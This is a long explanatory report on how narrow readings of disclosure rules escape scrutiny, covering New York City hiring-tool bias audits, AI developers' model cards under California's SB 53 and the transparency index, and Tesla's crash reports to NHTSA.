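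| Does the rule cover the tool? | Yes | No |

At Employer A the tool counts for more than any other factor, while at Employer B it ties for first place. An applicant scores 30 from the tool, 80 from the recruiter and 70 on the test. The total is 57 at A and 58 at B, so both reject the applicant. If the tool had given 50, the totals would have been 65 and 66, and both would have accepted the applicant. The tool matters equally at both companies, but only A has to commission an audit and notify its applicants.

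A critic might argue that B's tool overruled the recruiter and so meets the third test. B could answer that nobody had reached a conclusion before the marks were added up. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted an even odder result. A tool with a 40% weight can fall outside the rule while one with a 15% weight is covered, if the second employer gives each of its many other criteria less than 15%.

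These employers have written their weights down, but a recruiter who spends a minute on a score and a résumé probably couldn't say which counted more. The rule doesn't require employers to publish the weights, so outsiders can't check them. Unlike the federal "principal basis" test, the greatest-weight test can apply to only one criterion in each decision.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the best-known search for these disclosures. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched company websites and job listings as an applicant might, but did not apply, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students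 had missed.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff. The pool the researchers sampled from also included employers from their own pilot search, which had found 14 with audits, so the 5% probably overstates how common audits were among companies that hire Cornell graduates.

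But some audits were hard to find. The researchers found two of the 18 only by emailing the employers. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported five companies' results from an early search, although the Cornell researchers' pilot had found 14 employers with audits within a month of the law taking effect. A longer search could raise the count even if no employer changed its behaviour.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had anything to post. The 18 audits the students found would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. Even the count of 18 covered employers is slightly uncertain, because one posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

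### Why an audit may be missing

Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for this problem. The term describes what the public knows about an employer rather than what the employer has done.

The study lists seven possible explanations for a missing disclosure, which have different legal consequences.

| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
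| It uses no such tool | No | Software contracts |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the rule covers the tool | Interviews with staff |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not apply | Only if that decision is wrong | The weights it gives each criterion |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool | The date of first use |
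| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool | The auditor's records |
| It has an audit and sends notices by email or post | Not over the notice, but it must still post the audit summary | A copy of the notice |
| It has posted the material somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to find | A longer search |

Only the third explanation can involve a narrow reading, and the study offers a little direct evidence of it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. A company could give that answer because it had no hiring software or because its software failed the three tests, so the replies don't show how many employers had decided that their software fell outside the law. Employers that were confident the law did not apply to them may also have been more willing to reply.

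Several employers stated on their websites that they did not use covered tools or did not rely on them "solely". Wright and colleagues point out that not relying solely on a tool is not enough to escape the law, because the rule has two other tests. An employer that stops at the first test is using the definition that the Chamber of Commerce asked for and the department rejected. The statements may just be loosely worded, though, and these employers might fall outside the other two tests as well.

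Other employers changed their hiring practices rather than their reading of the law, so they lawfully have no audits. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether.

Some employers also seem to have withheld audits deliberately. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down its audit, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

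Such employers may fear a discrimination case more than a city fine. In the decision model, the legal risk of publishing a bad result makes disclosure cost much more than the audit. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that the fine was the smaller risk, especially while the city was hardly checking.

If employers withhold bad results, the published ones should look unusually good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail to meet that threshold. But the published results look less favorable in a larger collection of audits.

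### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. A single report can cover several tools or jobs, so 116 is not a count of employers.

The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. An industry report had found that over 98% of the Fortune 500 used software to track job applications. The gap between these figures doesn't measure non-compliance, because some tracking software only stores applications, some companies may not hire in New York City, and others may use a score without giving it the greatest weight.

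In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, compared with nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell sample. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, as in the Cornell sample, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Some employers clearly publish unflattering results, though others may withhold them.

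Many of the ratios are also unreliable because auditors often do not know applicants' race or sex. Applicants can decline to give this information, and the city does not let auditors infer it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors therefore leave these applicants out of the bias calculation, even if the tool infers their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

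Auditors must state how many people they left out, which allows a reader to work out how much the gap could matter. Take the earlier example, in which 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced, and add 20 applicants whose sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues find the extremes by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group:

Lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

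Highest selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the rate would be 65 ÷ 120, or about 54%, and the ratio would rise to 1.08. When an audit reports a ratio of 0.9, the actual ratio could therefore be above or below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

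Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, ten of the 20 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.82.

The true mix may well be different again. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing company, warned the department in 2022 that people are more likely to withhold such information when they fear stigma. The rule also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the Cornell sample, employers omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The exemption keeps auditors from drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it often leaves the smallest groups with no result.

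Some audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The rules allow companies to pool their data, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted some results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a video-interviewing company. Another 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats applicants.

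Old audits can also disappear because employers often post a new one at the same address, overwriting the last. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have ignored the annual requirement, stopped using the tool, or decided that the law did not cover it.

### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

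The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

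Much of the gap probably reflects how carefully each side looked, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But all 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The exercise therefore covered only existing disclosures, like California's review of its second inventory, and could not identify an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply.

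The department relies mainly on complaints to find those employers. DiNapoli's auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, and those complaints never reached the department. It told one caller to complain to the employer.

Better call handling would fix only part of the problem. The department's guidance asks complainants to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool, let alone its name or how much weight its score carried. Employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

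In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources as a reason to keep relying on complaints. But few complaints are weak evidence of compliance when applicants can't see violations and most test calls were misrouted. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding potential violations without them.

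Sources disagree about whether the department could do more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or demand evidence, whereas Timko and Schmidt report DiNapoli's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed. Both may be partly right. The law lets the city go to court to correct a violation even if no one has complained, but it does not mention any power to obtain an employer's records.

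The department agreed to use interviews, tool demonstrations and reviews of system documents more often. These methods could show how much weight a recruiter gives a tool's score, which a website search cannot. They would be most useful at companies that have published nothing, but the department has not agreed to look for such companies.

The department may now have more capacity to do so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department is enforcing more aggressively in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study asks a representative sample of employers which tools they use and how they weight the results, it could provide the first estimate of how many employers should be publishing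 audits.

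## Reviews of the documentation that AI developers publish

Employers rarely announce which hiring software they use, but AI developers advertise their models, so anyone can notice when a developer sells a model without publishing a model card or system card. It is harder to tell whether the developer owed a report on that model. That usually depends on the meaning of words such as "frontier", "new" and "released", which the developer is normally the first to interpret.

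Reviewers check documentation in two main ways. Some score a developer's published reports against a checklist to see how much the reports leave out. Others compare a report's date with the date people could first use the model to see whether the report came late.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known checklist covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company released it, and 36 concern its use after release. One indicator is whether the developer has published the code and prompts that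 outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

Seven companies wrote reports for the researchers, who compiled the other six reports from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and then discussed their disagreements. The companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points, to 41 out of 100.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 initial judgements. If both awarded points at the initial average rate of about 31%, they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance, which makes kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, about 0.75. Legal experts had a somewhat lower kappa when they judged compliance with the AI Act, probably because it is easier to tell whether a company has published a number than whether its conduct satisfies a law.

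Finding the information was harder than scoring it. For the six companies that sent no report, the AI agent found material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found material the agent had missed on eight. A company can therefore lose a point because nobody found its disclosure.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, neither company shared any information about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduced those risks. Meta's score fell by about half from the previous year, and Fortune (2025) reports that safety researchers criticised its Llama 4 model card as too brief.

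The two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Both let people download their models' weights, so outsiders can run their own safety tests, but the weights don't reveal what data the companies trained them on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

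These scores are from 2025 and cover models such as Grok 3 and Llama 4, so they are weak evidence of what xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers publish now.

### Why the average score fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed the test for 2025, so the drop may not mean that companies had become much more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some of the revised ones are stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve.

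The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025, and all scored below the average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their addition accounts for roughly half of the apparent fall.

The number of companies that sent in reports also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the researchers contacted in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. The decline matters because the 2024 reports revealed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The score of Mistral, a French developer, fell 37 points in the year it stopped writing its own report, though the company may have withdrawn little that was already public.

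Some disclosures did stop. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. This comparison is more informative than the change in the average because it covers the same company and the same facts.

### Models that the Index does not examine

For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), each participating company chose one flagship model in consultation with the researchers. OpenAI's was o3, so the assessment did not examine GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that spring without a system card. In principle, a company could document its flagship thoroughly, publish nothing about its other models and still score 95.

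Publishing a report late also has little effect on the score. Only two indicators measure whether a company published test results at the same time as the model, one for capabilities and one for risks. The researchers began scoring in July 2025, so a report published before then could earn most of the same points even if it came out months after its model.

Companies can also decline to take part. One told the researchers that it did not view itself as an AI developer, a very narrow reading of the term. Another argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

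Other reviews have a similar limitation. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns AI companies' documentation into trading cards so that readers can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting. It is a clever way to get people to read the documentation, but it is a poor tool for finding undocumented models because it is built from existing documentation.

A reviewer could test coverage by using a developer's price list to identify every model that outsiders can pay to use, looking for a report on each, and asking the company to explain any gaps. The researchers who searched for hiring audits in New York had no comparable list to start from.

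### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. According to Fortune, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

New dangers will probably appear first in a company's most capable models, so it is defensible to test those the most. But if "frontier" means only a company's best model, every other model it sells is exempt, however capable. A model could also lose its frontier status just because the same company released a better one.

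GPT-4.1 was a significant release by OpenAI's own account. In its launch post, the company described substantial improvements over the older GPT-4o at building web pages and reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time.

Safety results for GPT-4.1 were available by May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reports that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Both o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher. GPT-4.1 did much better on human-written prompts of this kind, scoring 0.96. The StrongReject result is a good argument against exempting models below the frontier from safety disclosure, since a model that is less capable than o3 can also be easier to misuse, and a business choosing between the two would want to know if it is.

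California's SB 53 uses a fixed amount of training compute to define a frontier model, so a company's second-best model can qualify. The law did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. Even if it had, outsiders could not easily have checked whether it covered the model, because OpenAI discloses very little about how it builds its models. OpenAI earned at most three of the Index's 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. This is another case of null compliance, although the public knows that the model exists.

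California could fix this by changing the definition. Its technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update it, and must aim, among other things, for a definition that people outside the company can verify.

OpenAI has since published a card for a model that is clearly not frontier, an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. It released the classifier in November 2026, along with details of how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had been relying on a handful of opaque classifiers for this work. The card is useful because platforms need to know how well the classifier performs, regardless of how it ranks against OpenAI's other models.

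### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "experimental" releases

Google accepted that it should publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro but disagreed with its critics about when. PauseAI, a campaign group that later organised an open letter about the case, compiled a timeline of the early events.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" available free to anyone, with no safety results |
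| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that there is no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| August | British lawmakers accuse Google of a breach of trust |

Google said that an experimental release let it collect feedback and improve the model before the production launch, when it would publish a model card. It said it had already run safety tests. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google added that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the report for the 2.5 series would follow when the series became "generally available".

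Fortune (2025) contrasted the missing report with promises that Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken those promises was "inaccurate". When the card came out, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the documentation "meager".

Google's distinction is much less persuasive for a model that anyone could use than for a trial with a few hundred testers, where it would make sense. The public could misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The open letter made the same point and asked Google to define deployment clearly.

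In a footnote to a revised version of the card, Google said that the model it had been calling "Preview" would now be "Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" referred to a newer version. The change was probably just meant to tell the two versions apart. But if a report is due when a model leaves the experimental stage, a company could move the deadline by renaming the stages.

Google's practice seems to have improved. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, Google promised more essential information than earlier cards had contained. It did not wait for general availability this time to publish the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The model was still in preview, and its identifier in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* documentation still includes that label.

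A company could make the same argument under SB 53, which does not treat giving access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The company could claim that a free public preview is one large evaluation. That claim would be hard to defend for a service with a mass audience, but the law sets no limit on the number of testers.

The word "released" is also ambiguous. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users. Vetted customers are still third parties under SB 53, so OpenAI would normally have to publish a report if the model was large enough to count as frontier, even though many people would call such a model unreleased.

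### Deep Think and "substantially modified" models

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems, without publishing a new report. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google for new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had also tested the update and was satisfied with its safety.

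The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said that the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think a week earlier. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of that model's predecessor. Google's statement is consistent with this, but "core intelligence" could also mean a technique that both systems shared.

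About six months earlier, Google had also published a separate card for an earlier version of Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google evidently did not think then that a report on the underlying model was enough.

SB 53, which was in force by February 2026, requires a report no later than the deployment of a "new" frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If Deep Think was already running the model behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that model exceeded the compute threshold, Google's report was a week late. If Google had only found a better way to run the old model, it could argue that it had not modified the model, even though the updated Deep Think scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro.

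In a 2025 proposal, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggested requiring a system card for a new model or for "a substantial and new capability" in an existing one. This trigger would apply whether the improvement came from new weights or from a better way of using the old ones, which would avoid argument over whether the model itself had changed. But in a later post about SB 53, Anthropic proposed that companies update their cards when they have "substantially modified" a model, which is closer to California's language.

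The law leaves it to large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Outsiders can at least hold a company to its stated criterion, if that criterion is specific enough to apply.

### Late, lawful or a broken promise

A late report is not necessarily unlawful, and a company can break a voluntary promise, though critics often describe all these cases as broken promises.

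| Model | What was missing | Was the report late? | Was this unlawful? | Did the company break a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A system card | OpenAI declined to publish one | No, SB 53 did not exist | Only if its promises covered models below the frontier |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Any card for 22 days, and a longer report for about three months | Yes, counting from public access | No, SB 53 did not exist | Yes, if an "experimental" release counts |
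| Gemini 3 Deep Think | A new report for seven days | Yes, if it ran the newer model | Possibly, if that model also exceeded the compute threshold | Unclear, because Google had promised evaluations and said it had run them |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.1 was in one respect the most transparent of the three, because the company said it would not publish a system card and explained why. Critics could then dispute that reason, whereas with Deep Think they had to ask for one.

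Some disputes about a model's documentation arise even when the developer has published a report. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and the dispute described in Fortune (2026) is about which safeguards the model needed under OpenAI's own capability thresholds.

A report published on time can lawfully omit all safety results. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less has to provide only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the legislature simplified the disclosure requirements during drafting and set less stringent reporting requirements for smaller developers.

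Readers also need exact dates to check whether a report was published on time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March 2026. Google dated its Gemini 3.1 Pro card only "February 2026" and reserves the right to update its cards, so a reader would need an archived copy to confirm the day it first appeared. SB 53 requires the report to include the model's release date but not the report's own date.

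*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists a maximum fine of $1 million per violation for a large developer. The law's revenue threshold for large developers works out at about $1.4 million a day, so the fine is less than a day's revenue for any of them, and bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

When a company removes sensitive details from a report, SB 53 requires it to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. The law has no similar requirement when a company publishes no report because it has decided that a model is neither new nor substantially modified.

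### Whether a minor update needs a full report

Developers can reasonably object to writing a full report for every update. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve its models more often and with less training, so it needs tests it can repeat quickly. A developer that updated a model every week would have to write 52 reports a year, and few people would read them.

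A shorter report could solve much of this problem. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes the model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series and names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison, so readers can concentrate on the differences.

The same card shows the risk of relying on version numbers. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability, although its version number suggests a modest update. A model with "High" capability could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. Deep Think kept its name in February even though it may have been running a new model.

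A company also has to test an update to know that it is minor, and publishing a page of the results should take little extra work. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep reports short, but not to skip them.

Small updates can also add up to a large unreported change. Suppose a company reports only when a model improves by more than 15% on some test, and each of five updates improves it by 10%. If the company compares each version with the one before, it never has to report, although the fifth update leaves the model 61% better than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). If it compares each version with the last one it documented, it has to report the second update, which brings the improvement to 21%. Whether the company must report depends on the version it compares against, so a rule that specifies only the threshold is incomplete.

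### Models used only inside the company

None of these checks works for a model that a company does not release. Outsiders may not know that it exists, and SB 53 requires no public report on it.

Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff who specifically need them. The office must publish anonymised information about safety incidents every year, but it has no similar duty for the summaries.

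The phrase "any assessment" leaves some room for a narrow reading, because a developer that assesses few of its internal models has little to summarise. Although the developer writes its own framework, the framework must describe how it assesses these risks, which should prevent the most extreme narrow readings.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, covers internal use more narrowly than the law does. The law asks developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its risk process to externally deployed models and, "in some cases", to internal ones, but only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. It therefore treats the law's example as the whole category. Read literally, the framework would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to help make a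 biological weapon.

OpenAI may well do more than this in practice. Its separate Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability, and for security controls while such models are in development. OpenAI also says its internal practices can go beyond the law. But Kodama and Chen explain that the commitments in a developer's SB 53 framework are legally binding, so it matters which document contains a promise.

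Employees are the most likely source of independent information about internal models. California protects workers who tell the government, or a colleague with authority to investigate, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53. An engineer might know that a powerful model had been running for months, but would also need to find out whether anyone had assessed it and what the company had told the state.

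## Incident reports checked against definitions and independent records

The practice of checking incident reports against independent records is most developed for automated vehicles. A serious car crash usually leaves records the manufacturer does not control, such as a police report, a local news story or a lawsuit. An outsider who suspects that a company reads "reportable crash" narrowly can check whether the crashes in those records appear in the official data.

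As with government inventories, the search for omissions has to start from outside records, because the official data contain only the crashes that companies reported. Even then, the omission rate is uncertain. If court files identify 20 crashes in which an automated system was running, and the official data contain 17 of those, the company left out 15% of that group. But a company that has been sued knows about the crash, so the missing share could well be higher among crashes that never reach a court.

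### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. A system's level determines which crashes its maker must report.

| Level | What the human does | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives, with help on either steering or speed | None |
| 2 | Supervises constantly while the system handles both | Those involving a death, hospital treatment, an air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
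| 3 | Stays ready to take over when asked | All of the above, plus tow-aways and most smaller crashes |
| 4 and 5 | Can be a passenger, at Level 4 only in certain conditions | The same as Level 3 |

The order's other definitions leave little room for a narrow reading. A car is "involved" in a crash if it allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, even if it touched nothing. A system counts as "engaged" even if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not activate. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system switched itself off just before impact. A company has "notice" of a crash once it hears of one from any source, including the press, whether or not it has verified the facts.

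NHTSA also tells companies to read "and" and "or" in whichever way makes the order cover more incidents. Unlike OMB's advice to err on the side of inclusion, this rule applies even when a company feels sure of a narrower reading.

The definition of "notice" may still leave a gap. It lists facts a company need not verify before its duty to report begins, such as a death or an air bag deployment, but does not include whether the system was engaged. A company whose own data show the system was off could therefore conclude that it had nothing to report, even if a lawsuit alleged that the system was on. Nobody outside the company could check whether it was right.

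### Matching redacted reports with the news

Fred Lambert of the electric vehicle news site Electrek has been matching Tesla's official reports with fatal crashes that local newspapers covered as ordinary accidents. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) puts Tesla's share of all Level 2 crash reports at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla probably also has the most miles driven with such systems, so the large share does not show that its cars are more dangerous.

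NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. It instructs companies to keep these claims "narrowly tailored". Lambert found that Tesla blacked out the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs.

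The reports still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash, and time of day in Coordinated Universal Time. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, converts the time to local time, compares it with the time the police gave, and then checks the other details. One match is a crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's heavily redacted report records its driver-assistance system as engaged.

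Under the order's definition, a system can count as "engaged" even if the driver switched it off 20 seconds earlier, so the term does not establish that the system steered the car across the median. The broad definition makes it harder to leave crashes out, but readers need the written account to learn what role the system played, and Tesla redacts that account.

Lambert's search starts from the official data, so every match is a crash that Tesla reported. The matches are good evidence of how little a report can reveal, but they are not evidence that Tesla reads the order's categories narrowly.

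### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The order then in force required most of those reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others over time. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

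A data fault would explain the delays without any narrow reading. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, NHTSA lists more than 100 late reports and asks when Tesla first had notice of each crash. It also requests a history of system outages since August 2021 and an account of communication problems with parts installed in the cars. Beyond the delays, NHTSA asks Tesla to name any source of data for which its reporting might still be incomplete.

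Two of NHTSA's questions directly concern how Tesla interprets its duty. NHTSA asked what Tesla does when a customer complaint or lawsuit alleges something that the company's vehicle data do not corroborate, which is close to the gap in the definition of "notice". It also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver, and asked why Tesla had not reported it. Here NHTSA started with an independent record and checked it against the official data, which is more useful than working in the other direction.

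Tesla may have had a good answer, because the order did not require a report if the car's data showed that no automated system had been engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. The public cannot tell, because Tesla marked information in its reply as confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asks NHTSA to keep that information secret "in perpetuity", partly because it reveals how the company identifies and investigates incidents. An outsider would need to know how a company identifies incidents to find a narrow reading, though competitors might well learn something from the same information.

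Another NHTSA investigation also points to poor data. While examining how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software performs in fog and glare, NHTSA learned that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the software was engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla did not report one fatal crash from November 2023 until June 2024.

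The inquiry into late reports has not produced a public outcome. TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe* (2026), a post on a parts seller's blog and so a fairly weak source, listed the inquiry among five federal investigations of Tesla still under way in April 2026. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report filed 200 days late could cost about $5.6 million, and the limit for a related series of violations is about $139 million. F in the decision model is therefore high, but whether Tesla pays depends on how NHTSA judges the company's explanation.

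### When the regulator narrows the category

NHTSA has amended its order three times since issuing it in June 2021. Under NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), companies had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing. The 2025 amendment dropped this trigger. The maker therefore no longer has to report a crash in which a car with Level 2 assistance hits another car and one of them is towed, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The amendment also gave companies five days to report serious crashes, where some previously had one day.

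FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, saying the changes let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". The law firm Sidley had heard speculation that NHTSA would repeal the order, but its *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the amendment kept the order's basic structure and significantly eased some duties.

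From June 2025, the amendment should reduce every company's reports of Level 2 crashes with no consequence beyond a tow. It could not explain an earlier fall in one company's reports, or reports that had always been low compared with those for similar cars from other makers. NHTSA archives the data from earlier versions of the order and says it can still penalise companies for breaking those versions, so an investigator can check each crash against the version in force at the time.

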